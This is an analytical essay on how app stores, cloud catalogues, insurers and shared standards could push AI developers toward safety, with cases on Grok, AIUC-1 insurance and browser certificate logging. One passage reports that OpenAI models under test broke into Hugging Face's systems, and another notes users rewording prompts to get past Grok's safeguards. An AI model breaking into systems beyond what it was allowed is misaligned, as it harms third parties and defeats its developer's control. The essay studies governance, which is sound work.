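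The delay penalised xAI, which lost sales through Microsoft while the preview lasted. Testing a model during a preview is also a better check than a store's response to a scandal, because it happens before most customers have the product. A buyer with only a few engineers could hardly run comparable tests on every new model.

It is less clear what the tests changed. A content filter is separate software that screens what users send to a model and what the model returns, and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. It can be added without changing the model. If a customer asks for a tirade against an ethnic group, the model may still write it, but the filter stops it from reaching the customer. We therefore can't tell from the filters whether xAI also improved the model before the wider release.

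This may not matter much to the customer. A company with a chatbot on its website cares about what visitors see, and Microsoft can adjust a filter faster than a developer can retrain a model. Most products need several layers of protection anyway. But a filter in Microsoft's catalogue doesn't protect people who use Grok through X or buy it directly from xAI. Customers may also be able to loosen a filter that is only on by default. And a filter that checks one message at a time is poorly suited to an agent whose steps look harmless individually.

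A developer that expects every large catalogue to add its own filter could have less reason to spend money on making the model itself refuse harmful requests. In the economic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a developer may do less when a company further along the chain has to make up the difference. A catalogue can avoid this by setting a pass mark that the model must meet without the filter, and adding the filter afterwards.

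### When a developer can sell elsewhere

Amazon and Google also offered later Grok models. This gives xAI more ways to reach business customers, so a refusal by any one catalogue harms it less. It doesn't prove that either company undercut Microsoft's standards, because both may have tested the models and found them good enough.

Suppose a developer earns $10 million in profit through each of three catalogues, and complying with a safety standard would cost it $8 million. One catalogue drops the model. Most businesses already have an account with another cloud provider, so customers who account for $8 million of the developer's profit from that catalogue buy the same model elsewhere. The developer does not comply, because it loses only $2 million by refusing.

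If all three catalogues refused the model, customers would have to buy directly from the developer. If only half of them did, the developer would lose $15 million, nearly twice the cost of complying. But a catalogue that refuses alone sends $8 million of the developer's business to its competitors, which earn the fees on it, so each catalogue would prefer the others to refuse first.

App stores have fewer competitors than cloud catalogues, because a phone usually has one main store. A developer whose app is removed can still offer its model through a website on the same phone, but it loses payments through the app and new users who look only in the store. That loss would be heavy for a small company whose whole business is one app, but less so for xAI, which also has X, its own website and business customers.

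Removing an app from a store can stop it from gaining users, but doesn't take it away from people who already have it. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps from the October investigation and Google six, by the Tech Transparency Project's count, but the removed apps still worked on the test phones.

Payment companies could in principle close some of these gaps, since a website that sells subscriptions needs a way to collect payment. In August 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories wrote to technology and financial companies, asking them to act against sexual imagery made without consent. The coalition that EPIC joined says the companies disregarded such requests. The card networks' data-security rules show that they have great power over merchants, but they would have to choose to use it for this purpose.

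### What reviewers cannot see

App stores review an app when its developer submits it, and can review it again with each update. An ordinary camera app changes little between updates, but a chatbot usually runs on its developer's own computers, so the developer can replace the model without updating the app on the phone. Apple could have approved a well-behaved version of Grok and had no occasion to review it again when the model changed the next day.

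Stores can partly solve this by testing apps after approval, using ordinary accounts and following the advertisements that bring in real users. They would also have to pay for subscriptions, because some apps offer their worst features only to subscribers. The Tech Transparency Project did some of this testing with a few phones and made-up photographs, so cost alone can't be what stops Apple and Google.

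App stores, like customers, can test only what a product does. Apple could see that Grok undressed people in photographs, but not whether xAI fixed this by retraining the model or by blocking certain words. NBC found that users got around the safeguards with new wording, which suggests the protection was shallow. A cloud provider that runs a model on its own machines is somewhat better placed because it can test the model as often as it likes and watch for unusual use, but it still sees only the finished model.

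A platform can enforce a standard alone only if it can check compliance itself. It can enforce a ban on sexual deepfakes, because anyone can type in a request and look at the picture. It has no means of checking whether a developer follows a rule about its internal conduct, but it could require a report from an auditor with inside access as a condition of listing.

### When the developer sues

A developer may go to court over a refusal. X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI under competition law in Texas on 25 August 2025. In the complaint, quoted at length in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), they mainly claimed that an exclusive arrangement had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. They said this gave OpenAI billions of prompts from iPhone users and made it hard for rivals to grow.

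The companies also accused Apple of pushing rival chatbots down the App Store rankings and of dragging out its review of their apps. Apple replied that its store was "designed to be fair and free of bias" and that experts chose featured apps using objective criteria.

When Apple rejected Grok's update in January 2026, Grok's developer, xAI, was already suing Apple for mistreating Grok in review. Removing the app would have given xAI a dramatic new example to show the court. This may have made Apple more patient and led it to keep its threat to remove the app private, but that is a guess, and Apple had plenty of other reasons to avoid a public fight with Musk.

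Apple is no longer in the case because Musk's companies resolved their antitrust claims against it, as Katz (2026) reported on 14 September in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. The settlement is confidential, and the court ruled that even OpenAI may not see it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. So we don't know whether Apple promised anything about Grok's rankings or review.

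The case against OpenAI continues. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the judge set a jury trial for 15 March 2027 and expects it to last no more than three or four days. OpenAI has asked him to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that its integration with the iPhone is not exclusive. The result is unlikely to settle how far an app store may go in rejecting a chatbot on safety grounds, because Apple, which runs the App Store, has left the case.

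Enforcing a rule evenly is probably a platform's best protection against such claims. If Apple had removed Grok on 21 January, xAI could have pointed to the dozens of other apps available that day that digitally undressed people, and asked why Apple had singled out a competitor of its partner. Apple could have answered more easily if it had applied one published test to every app, particularly a test written by someone else. An outside safety standard could therefore help platforms as well as burden them.

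Platforms also face legal pressure to remove more apps. In May more than 50 organisations wrote to state attorneys general, asking them to investigate and sue the app stores for enabling and profiting from deepfake abuse. Sherman, whose group sent the letter, expects real change to come only from outside the industry. If the attorneys general sue, leaving a dangerous app in the store could become as risky for Apple and Google as removing one.

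## Can insurers make a standard the price of cover?

A software firm can do without an app store, but it will struggle to sell to large companies without liability insurance. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes general liability cover as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want business customers. An insurer could therefore press firms to follow a safety standard by refusing to cover those that ignore it. It also has a motive that app stores lack, because it pays when an AI product harms a stranger who then sues.

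Trout argues for insurers as private regulators, and he has an interest in the argument because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it.

### How an insurer can govern its customers

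Suppose the firm that makes the hiring tool wants cover against lawsuits from rejected applicants. An insurer can influence how carefully the firm behaves in several ways:

- refuse cover until the firm meets a standard
- charge less if the firm takes more precautions
- set a deductible, so that the firm pays the first part of any loss
- monitor the firm during the policy, for example by testing its product
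- refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke the policy's conditions

Insurers need these tools partly because insurance makes customers less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a firm has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $10 million. A yearly bias audit costs $200,000 and cuts that chance to 2 per cent. The audit saves an average of $300,000 a year (0.03 × $10 million), so an uninsured firm would pay for it.

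If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the audit saves the firm nothing, so the firm drops it. A deductible of $1 million does not help much, because the audit then saves the firm only 0.03 × $1 million = $30,000. But if the insurer checks for the audit and charges $300,000 less when the firm has one, the firm buys the audit again. The insurer could also make the audit a condition of cover.

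In this example, insurance at best restores the precautions the firm would have taken without it. It makes the public safer only if something else was already making the firm careless.

### When the net effect is safer conduct

In his framework, Trout first asks what distorts a company's incentives before it buys insurance. He then asks whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses will be enough to both correct those distortions and offset moral hazard. If they are, he calls the result a net regulatory effect.

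One simple distortion is that the hiring firm may not have enough money to cover the loss. Suppose it has only $4 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so the audit is worth only 0.03 × $4 million = $120,000 to the firm, and it won't pay $200,000 for one. An insurer that has to pay the full $10 million would save an expected $300,000, so it has a reason to insist on the audit.

The firm has little reason to buy this policy, though. With the audit, a premium that only covers expected claims would be $200,000, and the audit's own cost would bring the total to $400,000. Going without the policy and the audit costs the firm only $200,000 a year on average. It will buy cover only if customers, lenders or the law require it.

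Trout finds several other distortions among frontier developers. They race for market share, an accident at one would harm all the others, and rivals benefit from safety research that one of them pays for. Young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. An insurer that covers many developers can gain from research that makes all of them safer, just as an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains when one house gets a fire-resistant roof.

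Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists is one of the more encouraging precedents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims data to find out what was going wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices got premium discounts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those decades, so it is hard to say how much of the fall insurers caused.

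*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers could do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. It finds much less potential in small, frequent product failures, because customers and courts already punish those. Most AI insurance on sale today covers product failures.

### AIUC-1 and the first policy

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. To be certified, a company goes through an audit every year. AIUC runs technical tests on the product every quarter, and an outside auditor collects the evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

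AIUC-1 is more specific than most AI standards. For hallucinations, where a model makes things up, it prescribes safeguards such as citations shown to users and filters that check answers against source documents, and it requires the agent to reach set scores in tests. Trout and colleagues note that ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires organisations to define and document their own checks. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, while ISO takes years to update its own. These comparisons come from the Trout report, whose lead author works for AIUC, a connection disclosed in the report.

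In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with a policy based on the certificate. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, in which testers tried to make the agents fail in ways that real AI systems have failed before. The policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer incorrect information. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a limit of $50 million for AIUC's product.

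Neither AIUC's announcement nor Zeltser's review gives the number of certified companies, so it is hard to tell how widely the standard has been adopted. ElevenLabs trains its own voice models, but Trout and colleagues group it with companies that build agents, such as Cursor and Harvey, rather than with frontier developers such as OpenAI. Certifying a frontier developer would have limited value anyway, because AIUC-1 covers how companies deploy agents and has no controls for the providers of the underlying models. OpenAI could get a customer-service agent certified without anyone checking how it trains its models or contains them during tests.

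Other insurers set conditions too. Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer QBE will cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for policyholders that can show they comply with the Act's governance framework.

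### One company with several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities and the ratings were too generous.

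AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a better incentive than an ordinary auditor has. In 2007, for example, a rating agency did not have to compensate investors when a security it had rated highly became worthless.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Leung and colleagues list AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, which normally pay most or all of the claims. Suppose AIUC would earn $100,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, and expected claims are $300,000. If AIUC bore all the claims, it would expect to lose $200,000 and should turn the agent down. If it bore a tenth of them, it would still expect to make $70,000. AIUC would also risk losing the insurers' trust,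 which may matter more to a young company than one year's claims. AIUC didn't explain in its announcement how it shares losses with the insurers.

Zeltser raises two further problems. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company can choose which of its products, tools and data the certificate covers. A customer might see the certificate and buy a product it doesn't cover. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

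### How much pressure reaches the developer

A deployer with an unsafe model could fail AIUC-1's tests and switch to a better model, or pay more for its insurance until it does. Trout and colleagues sketch a formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is how often a claim occurs, and exposure is how much the policyholder uses AI. The system factor depends on the product's design and safeguards, and the sector factor depends on the industry. Accumulation is an extra charge for the risk that many policyholders suffer losses together.

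Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year. One in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, so expected claims are $100,000 a year. The insurer applies a sector factor of 1.5 and an accumulation factor of 1.25, and keeps 20 per cent of the premium as profit. The premium is then $187,500 if the system factor is 0.8, for good safeguards, and $281,250 if it is 1.2, for poor ones.

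The safer system saves $93,750 a year. If the company has to switch models to get this discount and the switch costs $500,000, it needs more than five years to recover the money. Most companies would look for something cheaper, such as adding a filter to the model they already have. That may be adequate for a customer-service agent, but it gives the developer no reason to change the model.

Refusing to insure a company puts much more pressure on it than charging it a higher premium. If the company's customers require it to have insurance, losing cover could cost it most of its revenue. But this works only if the insurer cares which model the company uses, and many insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all.

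### Policies that leave AI out

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add either of two standard AI exclusions to their general liability policies. Verisk's ISO unit, an insurance-industry body unrelated to the organisation behind ISO 42001, wrote both. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI from cover for bodily injury and for advertising injury, which includes defamation and copyright claims. CG 40 48 excludes it only from cover for advertising injury, so an insurer would still pay if a chatbot's bad advice got someone hurt.

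Three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their ordinary liability policies, according to AI Central. WR Berkley's exclusion is especially broad and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely contain it. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and only wanted the option. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

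A blanket exclusion doesn't directly enforce a standard, because the hiring firm loses its cover whether or not it tests for bias, and the insurer no longer has a reason to ask whether it does. An exclusion can help indirectly by sending the firm to a specialist such as AIUC or Armilla, which sets conditions. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects many companies to buy back the cover they lose. But some may not notice the loss, because the exclusion is attached to a renewed policy.

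Many other policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in professional indemnity, public liability and cyber policies, among others. Silent cover often favours the policyholder, because courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer. But an insurer that hasn't considered AI can't charge more for careless use of it.

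Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, meaning that policies neither expressly covered nor excluded it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) presents this as the AIUC-led report's own finding, but the report takes the figure from another source. AIUC gains if insurers and their customers believe the estimate. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

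Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations they could classify from a product's public materials or the type of policy, 53 per cent were claims to cover the threat, 28 per cent were silent and 20 per cent were exclusions. These figures don't necessarily contradict the 90 per cent estimate, because they count products rather than money, so a small specialist policy counts as much as a form that thousands of companies use. Leung and colleagues also relied largely on marketing materials, and warn that the policy wording would probably show less cover.

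Both sets of figures are compatible with insurers enforcing a standard, but probably only a small part of the market could do so now. If the 90 per cent estimate is roughly right, most insurers are carrying AI risk without asking their customers to do anything about it.

### When thousands of claims come from one fault

Insurers can normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. AI makes this harder because, by Trout and colleagues' figures, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80 per cent of the market for AI models used by businesses.

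Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim this year. On average it will pay ten claims, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is less than 1 in 500. An insurer that collects $12 million in premiums and keeps another $10 million in reserve is reasonably safe.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update harms all of them. Each customer still has a 1 per cent chance of a claim, and the insurer's average annual cost is still $10 million. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Selling another 1,000 policies would make the first insurer's results more predictable, but it would double this insurer's worst loss.

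Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They can't price a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product designed for losses that accumulate across many insurers.

In practice the danger is less extreme than in the example. Customers use different models for different tasks, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not if the model has already given bad legal advice to 10,000 people.

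Insurers currently deal with correlated losses by setting low limits and excluding failures that come from the model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, because no deployer can control the risk. The exclusions are sensible for insurers, but they weaken insurance as a way to influence developers, because an insurer that doesn't pay for faults in the underlying model has little reason to check how the developer tested it.

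The exclusion could also be difficult to apply. If the hiring tool rejects qualified women, the cause may be a biased model or poor instructions from the software firm. The insurer pays for poor instructions but not for a biased model. It needs detailed logs to tell which was the cause, so it at least has a reason to require good record-keeping.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In an article for Lawfare, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage companies to reduce AI risks. They draw on the example of cybersecurity, where insurers have had decades to try something similar.

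The record largely supports them. Cyber insurers relied for years on annual questionnaires, which Trout and colleagues say policyholders often answered wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. When insurers were competing hard for customers, they had little power to insist on better security. Trout and colleagues think earlier pressure to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, might have reduced the surge in ransomware that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Large insurers didn't set up a joint company to share their data until 2021.

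Insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from a cyberattack. Trout acknowledges that some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from giving their findings to the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer from a lawsuit but leaves the company less able to prevent the next attack. Insurers could do the same after an AI agent causes harm.

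Cyber policies also cover too little for insurers to have much influence. An insured company's policy pays only 28 per cent of its losses in an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan their customers' systems continuously, often with information from cloud providers, and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. He thinks AI insurers can start with similar methods, because testing an AI system by attacking it is fairly cheap. He agrees with the sceptics that insurers need help from public policy, such as rules that make companies disclose incidents.

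He also argues that insurers can help even if they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, because premiums still rise with the size of the business and the amount of AI it uses, which discourages reckless expansion. This is a reasonable argument for using insurance to limit expansion, but insurance gives a developer no reason to comply with a safety standard if the premium is the same either way.

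Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable and its losses are well controlled. But an insurer can achieve that by raising prices, covering less or turning away risky customers, none of which necessarily prevents an attack. Even a lower breach rate among insured companies could mean only that insurers had picked the safer ones. Better evidence would compare breaches at similar companies before and after an insurer imposed its requirements.

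AI may also change too quickly for the methods that worked in cyber insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports data from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re on how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw. The average fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026. An agent that passes a test in January could be open to a new attack long before its next quarterly test. Gallagher Re also thinks standard benchmarks don't give insurers the information they need.

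### Do frontier developers need insurance?

Frontier developers already have some cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists policies for professional errors, general liability and cyber incidents, and reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far. These policies cap each claim and almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so developers are largely uninsured for a catastrophe.

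OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much cover as they want. Trout reports that insurers have balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies. But both continued to train and sell models without full cover.

Insurers may struggle to impose a standard on the major developers, partly because these companies have so much money. Trout's article puts the upper limit of commercial cover for any single company at about $20 billion, and describes the major developers' assets as enormous. A developer that rich can pay for many accidents itself, and may choose to do this rather than let an insurer inspect its work. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already own captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent, and a captive is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner.

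Trout finds little evidence in his article that the largest developers would be unable to pay for losses small enough for insurers to cover, but he warns in a later essay that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them. Ordinary insurance adds little for the smaller losses, because the developer already stands to lose its own money, and it couldn't cover the whole of a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars.

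Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. It would charge riskier developers more and check every developer's work. American nuclear operators have a mutual, and after the Three Mile Island accident they also set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Trout doubts that AI developers would form a mutual for catastrophic risks without government pressure.

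For now, insurers can influence a large developer mainly through its customers. OpenAI can probably manage without a policy of its own, but it could lose much of its business if insurers refused to cover thousands of deployers that use its models. This assumes that those deployers can't do without cover and have another model to switch to.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a kind of accident that existing insurance policies cover poorly. Trout and colleagues ask whether a policy's exclusions apply when an agent causes harm against its developer's wishes, and conclude that traditional policies don't adequately address this. An insurer might treat the break-in as a deliberate attack, because the models set out to get into the systems, or as an error by OpenAI, which did not intend it.

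AIUC-1 wouldn't have prevented the accident even if every company using OpenAI's products had been certified, because OpenAI was running unreleased models in its own tests. A deployer's insurer has no right to inspect those tests and would not normally pay for the damage. OpenAI's liability insurer could have a reason to ask about the tests, and so could Hugging Face's cyber insurer if it paid for the damage and tried to recover the money from OpenAI.

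Two months later, insurers still disagreed about whether to cover AI. In September, CSIS described the industry as retreating from AI and proposed four policy changes to strengthen the market. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that brokers faced a divided market with no clear standard. That division and the exclusions from AIG, WR Berkley and Great American began before the break-in, so they aren't evidence of how insurers reacted to it. Clearer evidence would be an insurer asking developers how they isolate models during testing and refusing cover to those without a good answer.

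## When do many adopters settle on one standard?

AIUC, Armilla and QBE each ask their policyholders for something different, so a developer loses little by ignoring any one of them. It would lose far more by ignoring a requirement that insurers, buyers and platforms all shared. In the 1980s, economists worked out how a group of adopters can settle on one standard, thinking mostly of telephones, computers and video players.

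### How expectations decide the winner

A telephone is more useful when more people have one, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, add some less direct forms. Buyers of a popular computer can expect more software for it, and owners of a common car can find a mechanic more easily. In their model, the most a customer will pay for a product is

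r + v(yᵉ).

Here r is what the product is worth to that customer by itself, yᵉ is the number of people the customer expects to join the same network, and v is the value of having them there. Customers must choose before they know how large the network will be.

The same reasoning applies to standards. Suppose 100 hospitals each decide which of two AI safety standards to require from suppliers. Standard A by itself is worth 5 to each hospital, and standard B is worth 3. Each standard is worth another 0.1 for every hospital expected to choose it. If the hospitals expect x hospitals to choose A and the rest to choose B, then A is worth 5 + 0.1x and B is worth 3 + 0.1(100 − x).

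| Hospitals expected to choose A | Value of A | Value of B | What each hospital prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 | B |
| 30 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 50 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 100 | 15 | 3 | A |

In this example, the hospitals settle on A, the better standard, only if they expect more than 40 of them to choose it. If they expect fewer, they all choose B and get 13 each instead of 15. No hospital can fix this by itself, because one that switched to A alone would get only about 5.

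Katz and Shapiro find the same pattern among companies selling incompatible products. If customers expect a company to dominate, it will, because they will pay more for its product. Katz and Shapiro also assume that each extra member adds less value to a network than the one before, so the fixed 0.1 is a simplification.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in a 1985 paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, whether an industry can get stuck on the worse standard. It won't if companies have identical preferences and know it, since each can switch first, confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure what the others want, each may wait for someone else to switch, even though all of them would gain. An existing group of users makes this worse. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that the first to switch suffer most from being incompatible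 with everyone else. They call the resulting delay excess inertia. The opposite can also happen, when a rush to the new standard strands people still using the old one.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have exaggerated the problem, because ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. In the hospital example, the owner of standard A could pay hospitals to leave B. The first hospital to switch would want 8, the eleventh would want 6, and after the fortieth none would need paying. The payments would total about 160, while the 100 hospitals together would gain 200 from ending up on A. The owner could afford the payments if it could later collect most of that gain in fees. A company that sells audits might be able to do this, but NIST could not, because it gives its framework away.

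### The weaker pull of a safety standard

A safety standard does not make products work together, but it can still become more useful as more companies adopt it. One reason is that a single audit accepted by every customer can replace many separate security questionnaires. If 50 customers each send a developer a questionnaire that costs $10,000 to answer, the developer spends $500,000. A single $100,000 audit would save it $400,000. Buyers can also compare models more easily when every developer reports the same tests. And insurers can pool their loss data if they all record incidents in the same way, as they did with anaesthetists.

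These benefits are smaller than those of compatibility. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a hospital that tests its diagnostic model properly protects its patients even if no other hospital does. The benefits also stop growing sooner as more adopters join. A buyer choosing among four models needs four comparable results, and does not care much whether a thousand other buyers read them. The saving on questionnaires goes first to the developer, and buyers share in it only if it lowers the price.

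A weak network effect matters most for companies that would rather not adopt the standard. Suppose one such company would be worse off by 4 if it adopted the standard alone. If each other adopter adds 0.1, the company will join once it expects more than 40 others. If each adds only 0.03, even 100 others add just 3, and the company never joins. But a weak effect also makes the better standard less likely to lose because adopters expect others to choose the worse one. If each adopter added less than 0.02, the hospitals in the example would choose A whatever they expected the others to do.

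When some buyers adopt a safety standard, others can have less reason to adopt it. If 60 of 100 hospitals demand a safer model and the developer retrains the one it sells to everybody, the other 40 get the safer model without asking for it. This free-riding barely arises with communication networks, since someone without a telephone can't receive calls.

### When the network protects the developer

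An AI product's network effects can work against the safety standard. Suppose 80 of 100 users have an office assistant whose developer ignores the standard, and the other 20 have a rival that complies. If each user adds 0.1 to their assistant's value to a buyer by sharing templates, writing add-ons and answering questions online, the popular assistant has an advantage of 8 − 2 = 6. A buyer who thinks the two are otherwise equal will choose the compliant one only if the extra safety is worth more than 6.

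Farrell and Klemperer, surveying the research, conclude that markets with network effects can tip to a monopoly, and that new companies then struggle to enter. They add that dominant companies often earn more when their products don't work with rivals' products. Katz and Shapiro predict that companies with large networks or good reputations will oppose compatibility, and that smaller ones will favour it. By the same logic, a leading AI developer may prefer its own safety framework to a shared one that makes it easy to compare the developer with its rivals.

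AI models have weaker network effects than telephones, because a model can answer questions even if it has only one user. Business customers have also spread their spending over several developers in recent years. Products built around a model are probably harder to leave than the model itself, because users accumulate shared files, add-ons and habits.

### How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

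A standard that few would adopt on its own merits can still become binding if companies that people cannot avoid require it. Web browser makers imposed standards this way on the authorities that issue website certificates.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the site really belongs to the bank. A certificate authority supplies it by signing a certificate. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and each can usually issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority endangers the whole web. In 2011 one of them wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to target internet users in Iran, as Stark, Sleevi and colleagues recount in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*

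Certificate Transparency is a standard meant to expose such certificates. It works like this:

1. The authority sends each certificate to public logs, which are built so that nobody can quietly delete an entry.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The website shows the browser its certificate and the timestamps.
4. The browser refuses to connect if the timestamps are missing.
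5. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

Google's Chrome acted first and tightened its requirements in stages. The dates below come from Stark and colleagues, Sleevi's 2017 message to the industry (*Certificate Transparency in Chrome*), and Keeler's 2025 Firefox announcement (*Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

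| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome stops showing a company's name beside the web address if its premium certificate lacks proof of logging |
| June 2016 | Chrome requires logging of new certificates from Symantec, one of the authorities that had issued certificates wrongly |
| October 2016 | Chrome announces that it will require logging from every authority |
| April 2017 | Chrome moves the deadline back six months, to April 2018 |
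| July 2018 | Chrome starts blocking unlogged certificates issued after 30 April |
| October 2018 | Apple's planned start for Safari |
| February 2025 | Firefox starts blocking on desktop computers |

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways to agree on a standard. Companies can negotiate before anyone commits, or one can commit and the others can follow. Chrome did some of both. It announced its own requirement, then held a two-day conference for 55 people from certificate authorities, other browsers and log operators. Sleevi says the extra six months would also help other browsers protect their users.

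The strength of the sanction mattered. Most authorities started putting proof of logging inside their premium certificates only in the month before the January 2015 deadline, which suggests that the deadline moved them. But the penalty was mild, since many users may never notice whether a company's name appears, and some authorities ignored it. Over the next three and a half years, Verizon's authority issued 8,556 premium certificates and left the proof out of 8,550. (Website owners could supply it another way, so some of these sites may have complied.)

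Blocking worked better. In the week ending 2 September 2018, about a month after Chrome started to block unlogged certificates, 99.5 per cent of the connections that needed proof of logging had it. Stark and colleagues mostly worked at Google, and they took this figure from Google's own data. An independent measurement of traffic at Berkeley found proof of logging in only about a third of connections (*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, 2018). The two results are compatible because the Berkeley figure covers all connections over a longer period, including those that used older certificates, which Chrome exempted.

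Chrome took a risk by acting early. Users clicked past nearly half of its warnings about unlogged certificates, and in 19 per cent of the help-forum discussions the researchers studied, users mentioned that the site worked in another browser. One wrote of downloading a different browser and "starting to like" it. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most errors after July 2018 belonged to governments, so Chrome often inconvenienced people who had official business to finish.

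Escaping that way is now much harder. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the combined market share of Chrome and Safari at over 90 per cent, so an authority whose certificates fail in both browsers has almost nothing useful to sell.

### What the logs caught

Logging gives others a good chance of discovering a false certificate, though it does not stop an authority from issuing one. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, cites Symantec, where the logs contained several certificates that the company should not have issued. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* reports that logging has exposed problems at a large number of authorities, many of which did not know about them.

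Outsiders can also check for faulty certificates. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes how its author, who runs a company that keeps a copy of every log, saw a report of one faulty certificate and searched the database for others. The case also shows that authorities still make mistakes years after logging became compulsory.

These discoveries are good evidence that the standard detects misconduct, but they don't show how many attacks it prevented, because nobody can count the false certificates that authorities decided not to issue.

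A dishonest log operator could promise to publish a certificate and then leave it out. Treitz proves that the basic system identifies the guilty party only if the log operator is honest. Chrome checks a sample of timestamps from users who have opted in, which can remove the need to assume the operator's honesty. No major browser looks up every certificate itself, partly because the operator could then reconstruct which sites people visit.

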